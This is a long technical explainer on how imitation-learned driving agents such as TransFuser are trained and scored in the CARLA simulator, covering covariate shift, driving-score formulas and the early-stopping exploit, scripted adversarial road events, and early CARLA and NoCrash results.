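# How Imitation-Learned Driving Agents Cope with Adversarial Road Events in Simulation

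## Imitation-learned driving and how CARLA scores it

An imitation-learned driving agent is a neural network that learned to drive from recordings of another driver, called the expert. It takes in camera images and often readings from LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. It outputs either a short planned path or direct commands for steering, throttle and brake. The agent is end-to-end if one trained network handles every step from sensor input to plan. The older approach uses separate modules for perception, planning and control.

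Most tests of such agents happen in simulation, partly because of cost and partly because researchers can't stage the most dangerous situations on a real street. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a child running onto the road. The paper introduced CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving with its own towns, weather, traffic and pedestrians, which most of the research described below uses. The ego vehicle is the car that the agent drives. A scenario is a scripted event with a place, a trigger condition and actors. An adversarial event is a dangerous situation staged on the agent's route, such as the tyres losing grip, the car ahead braking hard, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, or a driver running a red light. Adversarial events are unrelated to adversarial images, such as the patterned patches that Wong, Li and colleagues (2025)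 used in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* to try to fool agents' networks into stopping or swerving.

### From sensors to controls

Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) built the TransFuser agent for CARLA. It joins the pictures from three cameras into one image 132 degrees wide. It also turns the LiDAR points into a map seen from above, covering 32 metres ahead and 16 metres to each side in squares of 12.5 centimetres. Each square holds two counts, one of points at or below the ground plane and one of points above it. A third layer of the map marks the next goal on the route. Goals can be hundreds of metres apart, so they show the general direction but not how to get round a stopped van.

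Two convolutional networks process the image and the LiDAR map. Transformer modules connect them, letting any part of one input influence any part of the other, so a distant traffic light in the image can affect how the model represents a crossing car in the map. The combined output is a list of 512 numbers that summarises the scene. A small recurrent network then produces four waypoints, the positions where the ego vehicle should be at the next four time steps. It calculates each waypoint by adding a displacement to the previous one.

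Two PID controllers convert the waypoints into driving commands. A PID controller is a feedback rule that corrects an error based on its current size, its running total and its rate of change. One controller derives steering from the direction of the waypoints, and the other derives throttle and brake from the distance between them. The agent therefore brakes by placing the waypoints close together, and when it misses a pedestrian, it leaves the four waypoints at normal spacing. The camera and LiDAR input covers only a single moment. Chitta and colleagues left out history because earlier studies had found that it may not improve imitation-learned driving.

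### The expert and the loss

Training takes the simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning. An expert drives, and the simulator records what the sensors pick up along with where the expert went. The network then learns to predict the expert's waypoints from the sensor data. For each recorded frame the main training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} \lVert \mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_t^{gt} \rVert_1$$

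where $\mathbf{w}_t$ is a predicted waypoint, $\mathbf{w}_t^{gt}$ is the expert's, and the bars add up the differences in the two coordinates. Suppose the expert brakes for a pedestrian and its waypoints lie 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 3 metres ahead, while the network predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The loss is 0.5 + 1.5 + 3 + 5 = 10. On an empty road, a network that places every waypoint 2.5 metres too far ahead also gets a loss of 10. Nothing in the formula refers to what stands in the gap. Chitta and colleagues add auxiliary tasks, among them detecting other vehicles and labelling pedestrians in the image, which push the network to represent road users, but the waypoint term itself treats all metres alike.

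In CARLA the expert is usually a program. It can read privileged information, such as the exact location and bounding box of every moving object, directly from the simulator instead of working it out from images. TransFuser's expert follows a precomputed path and has only three target speeds: 4 metres per second normally, 3 at junctions, and 0 if it predicts an infraction. To predict collisions, it projects every road user forward in steps of 50 milliseconds, for four seconds at junctions and one second elsewhere, assuming that other drivers hold their current steering and throttle. It stops if the ego vehicle's box would overlap another box unless the ego vehicle braked. This program produced 228,000 training frames at two per second, or about 32 hours of driving, with no human labelling.

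The agent under test gets none of this privileged information. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules of the simulator's public competition, forbid it, and teams that use it risk a ban. On Longest6, a set of 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, the expert had a driving score (a mark from 0 to 100, defined below) of 76.91, and its student, TransFuser, had 47.30. The expert still had collisions, despite knowing positions perfectly, because its forecasts are crude. The later section on TransFuser++ and LEAD covers what an agent learns from an expert that brakes for people hidden from the cameras.

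### Why small errors grow

Supervised learning normally assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. Driving violates this assumption because each action changes the next observation. If a network points the car one degree to the right of the expert's heading, its error on a recording is one degree in every frame, because the expert was driving and kept the car in the middle of its lane. When the network drives, the car is 0.7 metres off centre after 40 metres. The cameras now show a view that the expert rarely or never recorded, so the network's error may no longer be as small as one degree. This mismatch between training and test observations, caused by the agent's own errors, is called covariate shift.

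Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of how an imitation-learned policy's mistakes can compound. A policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert meets can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, in expectation, over $T$ steps of its own driving. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $T$ is 100, an agent that recovers immediately from every mistake makes 0.1 mistakes on average. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 5. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to about 19.

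Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the partly trained policy drive, records what the expert would have done in each situation the policy reached, adds those pairs to the data and trains again. A program with privileged information can easily supply the expert's answers. With DAgger, the expected cost grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$, as long as one wrong action adds only a bounded amount because the expert could recover within a few steps. That condition is reasonable for lane keeping, but it fails when a pedestrian is three metres in front of a fast car, because no driver could recover in time. The theory of compounding errors therefore explains drifting out of lane better than it explains a missed emergency stop, where one late decision can cause the collision.

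Covariate shift can still affect emergencies in another way. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) describe a turn at night after which a pedestrian stands on the road, barely visible until the headlights reach them a few frames before impact. Their agent, TransFuser++, did not brake in time. The expert would have slowed down before the pedestrian appeared in the camera image, so the training data held few or no examples of a car still at speed when its headlights suddenly revealed a pedestrian ahead. Zimmerlin and colleagues call covariate shift the likely cause but did not run an experiment to isolate it.

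### Open-loop error is a poor guide to driving

An open-loop test feeds an agent recorded sensor data and measures how much its plan differs from what the recorded driver did. In a closed-loop test, the agent drives, and its actions affect what happens next. Open-loop tests are fast and exactly repeatable, while closed-loop runs take hours per model. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put the spread between CARLA runs of the same model at about 5 points of driving score. Open-loop tests would therefore be a useful substitute if they predicted closed-loop results.

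Early evidence suggested that prediction error can be a poor guide to driving performance. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks and compared their prediction error with their driving in CARLA. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39. It rose to 0.77 when the validation data included cameras angled to the sides, whose frames resemble what a car sees after it has strayed. Two of the models had similar average error, yet one crashed in every trial and the other finished most of its trips. One visible difference was a brief, large steering error in a turn, which an average over thousands of frames hides, just as it could hide an error during an equally brief emergency stop.

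A planner can score well on recorded driving without seeing the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built AD-MLP, a small network whose only inputs are the car's own recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight. On nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded street scenes, its planned positions were 0.29 metres from the true ones on average, compared with 0.37 and 1.03 metres for VAD and UniAD, two well-known camera-based planners. Most nuScenes driving is nearly straight, so continuing the current motion is usually a very good guess. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) confirmed that the car's own motion dominates results on this dataset. In closed-loop testing, however, Zimmerlin and colleagues list AD-MLP with a success rate of zero on the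 220 short routes of Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with one safety-critical scenario per route.

In later work, Wang and colleagues again found no reliable link between displacement error and driving score, with a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven methods. A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, predicted driving score much better. NAVSIM uses recorded drives and checks each four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress. Its combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving score over eight methods. The sample is small, and the methods differ in sensors and training data, but the gap between the two correlations is large. The best single predictor was progress along the route, at 0.83. The collision check had a correlation of only 0.45, since all eight methods already passed it about 98 or 99 percent of the time. This is a drawback for studying adversarial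 events, because the part of the score that concerns crashes separates agents least.

Recorded traffic also cannot react. If an agent's plan cuts in front of another car, that car stays on its logged path, and the plan may still pass the test. Harder recordings make open-loop tests somewhat more reliable. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied driving than nuScenes, AD-MLP came last in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, but VAD had the lowest open-loop error while UniAD drove best. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats strong results on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive as different claims, and the agent drives only in Bench2Drive.

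### The driving score

Closed-loop tests in CARLA commonly use the driving score, which multiplies each route's completion, $R$, by its infraction score, $P$. Route completion is the percentage of the assigned distance that the agent drives. The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic offence. The driving score, $R \times P$, therefore runs from 0 to 100.

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists five infractions, each with a penalty factor that multiplies $P$ every time the infraction occurs. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps these penalties and adds others, including a factor of 0.7 for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and a penalty for driving much slower than nearby traffic. Version 2.1 replaced the factors with coefficients in a different formula, explained below.

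| Infraction | Factor in 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Under the classic rules, an agent that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35. A benchmark's overall score is the mean of its route scores. If the same agent then drives 20 percent of a second route without an infraction and gets stuck, that route scores 20 and the overall score is 27.5. Multiplying mean completion by mean infraction score would give a different result, 60 × 0.675 = 40.5.

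A collision does not end a run in CARLA, although straying more than 30 metres from the route or taking no action for 180 simulated seconds does, among other things. An agent that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route with no other mistakes gets a driving score of 50, while one that stops for the same pedestrian 40 percent of the way along and never moves again gets 40. Driving score alone is therefore a weak measure of how an agent handles an adversarial event. Many studies also report a success rate, the share of routes finished in time without an infraction, and neither of these runs would count as a success.

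### The gain from stopping early

Multiplied penalties had a side effect that showed on long routes. Leaderboard 2.0 supplies validation routes that average 12 kilometres, with around 100 scenarios on each. Every extra kilometre adds a fixed amount to route completion, but it also shrinks the infraction score by a constant proportion, and on a long enough drive the shrinking wins. Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out the consequence. Let $L$ be the route length in kilometres, $x$ the fraction driven, and $I$ the factor by which an agent's typical infractions reduce its score per kilometre. The expected driving score is then roughly

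$$DS(x) \approx 100 \, x \, I^{xL}$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the expected score peaks at $-1/\ln I$ kilometres on any route longer than that. They estimated $I$ = 0.43 for their agent, so the best place to stop was about 1.18 kilometres into routes of roughly 10.3 kilometres. The formula gives an expected score of 4.2 there, against 0.02 at the finish. On routes of that length, any agent with $I$ below 0.907 gains by stopping early, and one vehicle collision every five kilometres is enough to bring $I$ below that threshold.

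Zimmerlin and colleagues then used early stopping, setting the target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres. On the validation routes, the version of TransFuser++ trained on all towns completed 68.53 percent of the distance without early stopping and had a driving score of 0.96. With early stopping, completion fell to 11.47 percent and the score rose to 5.10, though the driving was no better. No good entry on the competition's test server had completed much more than 18 percent of its routes, so the team inferred that all the good entries stopped early in some way, by design or otherwise.

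Their proposed repair was to use the per-kilometre factor $I$ itself as the penalty, so that the expected score rises in a straight line with distance. CARLA chose another. Announcing Leaderboard 2.1, in force since March 2025, CARLA wrote that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish, and gave the exponential penalty as the reason. The new infraction score is

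$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ counts the infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is the coefficient in the table. For a single infraction little changes: one pedestrian collision still gives 0.5, one vehicle collision gives 0.59 instead of 0.60, and a red light gives 0.71 instead of 0.70. The route that scored 35 now scores 100 / (1 + 1.0 + 0.4), or 41.7. Repeated infractions are where the formulas part. Ten vehicle collisions used to leave a factor of 0.006 and now leave 0.125.

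If infractions come at a steady rate, the new score rises with every kilometre driven, though more and more slowly. If all the infractions behind $I$ = 0.43 were vehicle collisions, about 1.65 per kilometre, the agent would score about 4.9 points by stopping at 1.18 kilometres and about 7.7 by finishing the route. Stopping early raises the score only when infractions are unevenly spread along the route. For example, under both the old and new formulas, an agent that has driven 90 percent of the route without an infraction and is about to hit a pedestrian would score 90 by stopping for good and 50 by driving on and finishing.

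CARLA advises against comparing results from version 2.0 with results from 2.1, but scores may not be comparable even when the version is known. Bench2Drive kept the multiplied factors, and researchers score it in two ways. One method counts slow driving as an infraction, while the other reports it as a separate efficiency figure and relaxes the time limit. Wang and colleagues note that the same agent, Hydra-NeXt, has a driving score of 65.89 under the first method and 73.86 under the second.

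## How CARLA stages a slippery road, a braking car, a hidden pedestrian and a red-light runner

CARLA's dangerous events derive from crash statistics. In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, published a typology of pre-crash scenarios based on crash records from 2004. It lists what vehicles were doing and what went wrong just before they crashed. *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements* (Rao, Deosthale and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a later version with 36 types, drawn from crashes between 2011 and 2015. Most of the types fall into nine groups, such as control loss, pedestrian, rear-end and crossing paths. These groups cover 94 percent of fatal crashes and 89 percent of police-reported crashes in which a light vehicle made the critical action.

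All four events in this section match crash types in the typology: control loss without prior vehicle action, a rear-end crash with a decelerating lead vehicle, a pedestrian crash without prior manoeuvre, and straight crossing paths. "Prior action" means a manoeuvre such as a turn or a lane change. The phrase remains in CARLA's category names, so a pedestrian who runs into the road falls under "obstacle avoidance without prior action".

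The typology names situations but gives no measurements. Rao and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes an event in plain words, such as "a pedestrian steps into the road". A logical scenario adds variables and their ranges, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. CARLA's developers took functional scenarios from crash records and had to choose the distances and speeds themselves. They wrote these values into ScenarioRunner, a program that places and controls the actors in an event. ScenarioRunner was introduced with CARLA's *release 0.9.2* (2018), and its first examples included a car losing control on a bad road and another running a red light.

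### Ten types, then 38 or 39

Leaderboard 1.0 has ten types of scenario. Four are the events in this section. The other six are a bicycle crossing just after a junction, a slow vehicle to overtake, a stationary vehicle to pass while traffic approaches, a left turn across oncoming cars, a right turn into crossing traffic, and a junction without signals. Leaderboard 2.0 adds highway merges, cut-ins, opening car doors, emergency vehicles and parking manoeuvres, among others.

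Sources differ on how many scenario types the newer list contains. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* has 21 numbered entries and three lettered variants, though its introduction still gives the number as ten. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) counts 38 types. *TaCarla* (Gorgülü, Dağ and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of driving recorded on the Leaderboard 2.0 routes, counts 36 in its text but names 34 in its table.

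Most of the disagreement is about what counts as one type. CARLA's entry for an obstacle in the lane covers a construction site, an accident and a parked vehicle. ScenarioRunner has a separate scenario for each, plus a second version of each in which the ego vehicle must swerve into the oncoming lane, so two entries on the official page become six in the code. The TaCarla table has 34 names, and two "V2" variants elsewhere in the paper bring the total to 36. CARLA's changelog for ScenarioRunner lists three more: a bend where oncoming vehicles cross the centre line, a car door that opens on a two-way road, and a scenario that only waits for the ego vehicle to leave a junction. That makes 39, or 38 without the last one. Other ways of splitting the list could give the same totals, and a higher total doesn't necessarily mean a more varied test.

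### What sets an event off

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes what each script in Leaderboard 1.0 does, based on a reading of the Python code. Each route has a list of trigger positions, each paired with an event type. When the ego vehicle reaches one, ScenarioRunner places the actors or changes the traffic lights. Some actors move immediately, while others wait for a further condition, such as the ego vehicle coming within a certain distance. Once the ego vehicle has left the area or got stuck, ScenarioRunner removes the actors, resets the lights and lets the agent carry on. Meanwhile, 100 to 200 background cars drive around the town under CARLA's built-in autopilot.

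ScenarioRunner 0.9.15, which added most of the Leaderboard 2.0 events, moved each scenario and its settings into the file that defines the route. It also rebuilt the background traffic, which now concentrates around the ego vehicle and adapts to the upcoming event.

The kind of trigger affects how hard an event is. With a distance trigger, a fast car gets less time to react than a slow one. ScenarioRunner can also use a time trigger, which fires when the ego vehicle is a set number of seconds away. This gives a faster car more distance, but only in proportion to its speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. ScenarioRunner can also adjust an actor's speed so that the actor arrives at the same time as the ego vehicle.

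### How much room a car needs

Suppose a car needs 0.5 seconds between the moment a danger becomes visible and the moment the brakes bite, and then slows at a steady 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. From speed $v$ it stops within

$$d = 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7}$$

The last column below shows what happens if a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, stays in the lane, and the car brakes without steering.

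| Speed | Metres covered in the delay | Metres covered while braking | Total | Pedestrian at 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 km/h | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | car stops |
| 30 km/h | 4.2 | 5.0 | 9.1 | car stops |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | impact at 32 km/h |
| 72 km/h | 10.0 | 28.6 | 38.6 | impact at 65 km/h |

Above about 41 km/h, even a car with perfect detection and brakes cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who appears 15 metres ahead. It can avoid the collision only by swerving or by having slowed down beforehand. If the pedestrian instead appeared two seconds' travel ahead, the car would have 16.7 metres to stop at 30 km/h and 40 metres at 72 km/h, which is barely enough at the higher speed.

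The speeds at the two ends of the table come from CARLA research. Li and colleagues let four agents drive on an empty freeway and found that TransFuser never exceeded 4 m/s (14.4 km/h), while InterFuser reached 5 m/s, and MILE and LMDrive reached 6.5 m/s. In the TaCarla recordings, the expert for Leaderboard 2.0 drives at up to 72 km/h. Li and colleagues also measured stopping distances by moving an obstacle further away until the car stopped short of it. TransFuser needed 1.9 metres to stop from 4 m/s, less than the 3.1 metres in the table, probably because the table's half-second delay is long for a program that can issue a new command at every simulation step. The slow agents of version 1.0 therefore had plenty of room in most events. Li and colleagues warn that such low speeds can hide faults that would show at higher ones.

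### The slippery road

In CARLA's description of the task, the ego vehicle loses control because of bad road conditions and must recover and return to its original lane. According to Li and colleagues, the event in the Leaderboard 1.0 script consists of three damaged areas 14, 48 and 74 metres ahead of the vehicle. They mention no change to steering, throttle or tyre grip.

The changelog also supports this. Release 0.9.10 removed the scenario's default randomness. CARLA did not add "actual noise to the ego's control" until release 0.9.15, and at first only on routes. The word "actual" suggests that the older script was supposed to disturb the car but had no real effect on it. Release 0.9.15 also fixed a bug that left some debris floating above the road.

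Even a low failure rate in the control-loss scenario on Leaderboard 1.0 therefore does not show whether an agent can control a skidding car. To pass, an agent only had to keep driving over some odd-looking patches of road. It could fail by mistaking the debris for an obstacle and stopping, which is a perception error.

In the newer version, the car may turn slightly when the agent steers straight ahead. This directly tests how the agent handles covariate shift, because the noise pushes the car off the expert's line and the agent has to steer back. But the changelog entry describes a change to the agent's commands, not to the road surface, and on real ice the longer stopping distance is at least as dangerous as the loss of direction. If the tyres could slow the car at only 2 m/s², the stop from 72 km/h would take 110 metres instead of 39.

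Rao and colleagues left this event out when they chose example scenarios for automated vehicles, because forcing a vehicle's steering to make it lose control tests whether it follows commands instead of whether it can drive. The objection has less force against CARLA's noise, which adds to the agent's commands and leaves the agent free to correct them. But the disturbance is still arbitrary, because its strength is set in the script and doesn't depend on the agent's speed as it enters the bad stretch, although choosing a sensible speed is a large part of driving on ice.

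### The braking car

In version 1.0, ScenarioRunner places a car 25 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. The car drives at a constant 10 m/s until it is 20 metres from the next junction, then brakes as hard as it can. According to CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios*, the basic car-following event ends when the ego vehicle stops close enough behind the lead car or time runs out.

A braking car is easier to avoid than a pedestrian because it keeps moving forward as it slows down. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower only needs a gap as long as the distance it covers before it starts braking. With a half-second delay, that distance is 5 metres at 10 m/s and 10 metres at 20 m/s, so a 25-metre gap is generous.

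Slow agents hardly face a braking car. While the lead car drives 50 metres at 10 m/s, an agent at 4 m/s covers 20, so the gap widens from 25 metres to 55 (ignoring the time either car takes to get up to speed). The lead car stops long before the agent gets near it, and the agent meets a stationary car close to a junction. This looks much like a queue at a red light, which is common in any CARLA training set. The braking car is the only one of the four events that Li and colleagues class as potentially safe, meaning that a safe response should exist.

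In the Leaderboard 2.0 scenario HardBreakRoute, ScenarioRunner makes all the background vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle brake hard, without adding a special car. The gap depends on how closely the agent was following, so tailgating makes the test harder, as it would on a real road. The scenario also puts more weight on judging speed. An agent such as TransFuser, which uses no history, can tell how far away the lead car is but can't measure how quickly it is slowing. It has to rely on indirect cues such as brake lights, or wait until the gap has visibly shrunk.

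### The hidden pedestrian

The version 1.0 script adapts to the width of the road. If the road has $N$ lanes, $M$ of them between the ego vehicle and the right shoulder, ScenarioRunner places a pedestrian $12 + 1.5M$ metres ahead who crosses at $3 + 0.4N$ metres per second. On a single-lane road this gives 12 metres and 3.4 m/s, about the pace of a steady run. On a three-lane road with the ego vehicle on the far left, it gives 15 metres and 4.2 m/s.

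CARLA's own description of the scenario, DynamicObjectCrossing, uses a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The cyclist suddenly rides into the ego vehicle's path, and the vehicle has to stop. After some time, the cyclist clears the road and the vehicle can continue.

The scenario also includes an occluder, an object that hides the pedestrian until the last moment. Version 2.0 expanded the scenario into several variants. In ParkingCrossingPedestrian, the occluder is a parked vehicle. In PedestrianCrossing, which CARLA calls the easier version, a group crosses at a crosswalk with no occluder. In another variant, a pedestrian crosses while the ego vehicle is turning.

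Li and colleagues class the original script as accidental, their term for cases where somebody breaks the rules or the traffic signals malfunction, so that a crash may be unavoidable. They object that the Leaderboard deducts the same points whether or not the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. The objection is right in principle, but the stopping distances suggest that it mattered little for the agents they tested. Even at 6.5 m/s, the highest top speed among those agents, a car needs only 6.3 metres to stop by the formula above, and the pedestrian is at least 12 metres away. A slow agent could also avoid a collision without ever noticing the pedestrian. At 4 m/s it takes three seconds to cover 12 metres, by which time a pedestrian who crosses without pausing has run about 10 metres and may have left the lane.

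The objection is stronger at the speeds of version 2.0. *CAPS* (2025) offers part of an answer. It trained a planner partly on logs from the Leaderboard team, in which a person drove every scenario by hand and scored 100 percent, so each event has at least one solution. This doesn't prove that an agent arriving at full speed could find it. A driver who knows what is coming can slow down before the parked van, and that may be the only solution for a fast car.

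### The red-light runner

In CARLA's description, a car waits at a junction and then runs a red light while the ego vehicle is approaching on green. The ego vehicle must stop, wait until the junction is clear, and then continue.

The version 1.0 script creates a similar conflict without a red-light runner. According to Li and colleagues, ScenarioRunner turns the lights green for the ego vehicle and the side road at the same time, so ordinary background cars can cross legally. This traffic is random, so a car may not arrive at the right moment. CARLA had similar trouble with earlier junction events, and according to the changelog, release 0.9.8 changed the lights in scenarios 7, 8 and 9 to make an encounter far more likely. If the side road is empty, an agent that looks only at its own traffic light passes, so an average over many such junctions includes some where the agent's response to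 crossing traffic was never tested.

Version 2.0 has a dedicated scenario in which another car runs a red light. Release 0.9.15 improved that car's behaviour and its synchronisation with the ego vehicle, and added a similar scenario for junctions without traffic lights, in which the other driver fails to give way.

Whether an agent can see the red-light runner in time depends partly on geometry. Two cars travelling straight at steady speeds towards a collision keep the same bearing to each other. If the roads meet at a right angle and the offender does 50 km/h, it stays 59 degrees to the side of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 km/h. TransFuser's cameras reach 66 degrees to each side, so the offender is in view unless a building hides it. If the ego vehicle travels at 4 m/s, the bearing is 74 degrees and the cameras miss the offender. The LiDAR map, which reaches 16 metres to each side, picks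 it up about 1.2 seconds before the collision. By then the ego vehicle is less than 5 metres from the crossing point, but it can still stop, because at that speed it needs 3 metres or less. Driving slowly makes the other three events easier, but here it leaves the agent dependent on LiDAR alone.

### What repeats, what varies, and what an agent can memorise

In version 1.0, the trigger positions are part of the benchmark, and the distances and speeds of the scripted actors follow fixed rules. CARLA has also removed other sources of chance. Release 0.9.10 made ScenarioRunner always pick the same scenario when several share a location, and it fixed a bug that made repetitions of a route start with different background traffic.

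Other conditions still vary between runs. Li and colleagues describe background cars that start at random points and choose their routes as they go. The agent may also reach the trigger at a different speed or in a different part of the lane. Li and colleagues found that CARLA can produce different sensor data even for the same state of the world, so they ran each test case five times.

Fixed scripts are useful because two agents can only be compared if they face the same event. Rao and colleagues also aimed for repeatable scenarios in their work for NHTSA. But fixed scripts are a problem for imitation learning because the training data come from the same scripts, so even if the test uses different roads, the same code moves the actors. TaCarla contains 452 recordings of DynamicObjectCrossing, 385 of the red-light runner, 338 of the pedestrian behind a parked vehicle, 281 of the hard-braking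 traffic and 255 of the control-loss event.

This can let agents learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. In version 1.0 the lead car always brakes 20 metres before a junction, so an agent that slows down before every junction can pass without paying attention to the lead car. In the hidden pedestrian scenario, the agent can learn to slow down for the object that hides the pedestrian. This can be reasonable, since careful people also slow down beside a parked van that could hide somebody, but it is a fault if the network has learned to respond to a particular object in a particular place. Such an agent may drive at full speed past a hedge that hides a child, and brake for the familiar object when nobody is behind it.

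An agent that is ready to brake everywhere loses little on a test route built around a single event, because something always happens there. *From Imitation to Exploration* used such routes, each 400 metres long with the trigger 100 metres from the start, because a full run of Leaderboard 2.0 would have taken more than a month. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) reports scores for individual scenarios alongside scores for long routes, where an agent also has to make progress and its errors have time to accumulate.

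A more direct check is to change the script so that the learned reaction becomes wrong. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a set of CARLA tests, does this with pairs of pedestrian-crossing scenarios. In one scenario, the pedestrian is in the ego vehicle's path when it arrives. In the other, the pedestrian starts from the same side of the road but has already cleared the path, because the trigger distance and sideways offset are different. An agent that brakes whenever it sees somebody crossing gets the first right but stops unnecessarily in the second. The pairs leave out background traffic and bad weather, so they isolate this one judgement but are weak evidence of how an agent would behave on busy streets. Other researchers have departed from familiar scripts by having a program search for dangerous situations instead of writing them by hand, or by staging events absent from the training data.

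## The first imitation-learned agents in CARLA, 2017 to 2019

Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced CARLA, also compared three driving agents in it. In the modular agent, a network labelled the camera image with classes such as road, lane marking and moving object. Hand-written rules then chose a path and triggered an emergency stop if an obstacle seemed likely. The imitation-learned agent was trained to copy about 14 hours of human driving. Its inputs were one forward camera, the car's own speed and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The third agent used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error over 10 million simulation steps, or about 12 days of driving. It was rewarded for speed and progress and penalized for collisions and for straying onto the sidewalk or the opposite lane.

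CARLA had no scripted adversarial events yet, so danger came from ordinary traffic, including pedestrians who could cross the road anywhere. On the hardest task, the agent had to reach a destination through this traffic within a time limit, and a collision did not count as failure. In the training town, the imitation-learned agent succeeded in 83 percent of episodes, the modular agent in 77 percent and the reinforcement-learning agent in 7 percent. In a second town that none of them had trained in, the figures were 38, 24 and 2 percent.

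Arrival rates made the first two agents look similar. The average number of kilometres each drove between infractions on this task separated them:

| Infraction | Modular, training town | Imitation, training town | Reinforcement, training town | Modular, new town | Imitation, new town | Reinforcement, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the opposite lane | 10.2 | 33.4 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.23 |
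| Hitting a static object | 10.0 | 5.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Hitting a car | 16.4 | 3.26 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 18.9 | 6.35 | 17.8 | 1.40 | 1.88 | 2.55 |

In the training town, the imitation-learned agent was the best at staying out of the opposite lane, but it hit cars five times as often as the modular agent and pedestrians three times as often. In the new town this gap closed, mainly because the modular agent got much worse. Its rules could not work when its perception failed to find the road. The reinforcement-learning agent's good record with pedestrians may come from the large penalty for hitting one, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest. It did not drive carefully overall, since it hit a static object every 420 metres.

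Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed the imitation-learned agent's collisions to the rarity of some events in its training data. Human drivers keep to their lane in nearly every recorded frame, but they seldom brake or swerve for a pedestrian. If they did so 50 times in the 14 hours of recorded driving, for two seconds each, those 100 seconds would make up 0.2 percent of the data, and a network that ignored pedestrians would still match the humans almost all the time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed staging more such events for training, but warned that robustness might also require better learning algorithms and network designs. They did not test their explanation by varying how often the events occurred.

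### NoCrash

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) introduced NoCrash, a benchmark built around the agent's reactions to other road users. The agent drives the same 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic, and in dense traffic with many pedestrians. Any collision above a fixed force ends the episode as a failure. Running a red light doesn't end an episode unless it leads to a crash.

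Their own agent, CILRS, took in one camera image and the car's speed. Its image network had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The expert was a program with privileged information that drove at 35 km/h on straight roads, slowed for pedestrians between 15 and 5 metres away, and stopped for any that were closer. CILRS learned from 10 hours of this driving and had these success rates:

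| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

On the 2017 benchmark's task with traffic, CILRS had scored 92 percent in training conditions and 90 percent in the new town and weather. That benchmark's lighter traffic and lenient collision rule had hidden most of the weakness that NoCrash exposed. NoCrash also showed that dense traffic was a bigger problem for the agent than unfamiliar surroundings. With no traffic, its success rate fell by 7 points when both the town and the weather were new. In the training town, dense traffic lowered its success rate by 55 points, to 42 percent. Of those dense-traffic episodes, 24 percent ended with the agent hitting a pedestrian and 18 percent with it hitting a vehicle.

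The agent may have handled most dangerous moments correctly despite its low success rate, because a dense route can contain many encounters and one crash is enough to fail it. An agent with a 92 percent chance of handling each encounter correctly would finish about 43 percent of routes with ten independent encounters. NoCrash results cannot distinguish such an agent from one that fails at a single, particularly difficult kind of event, because the traffic is unscripted.

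### More data, and twelve runs of the same training

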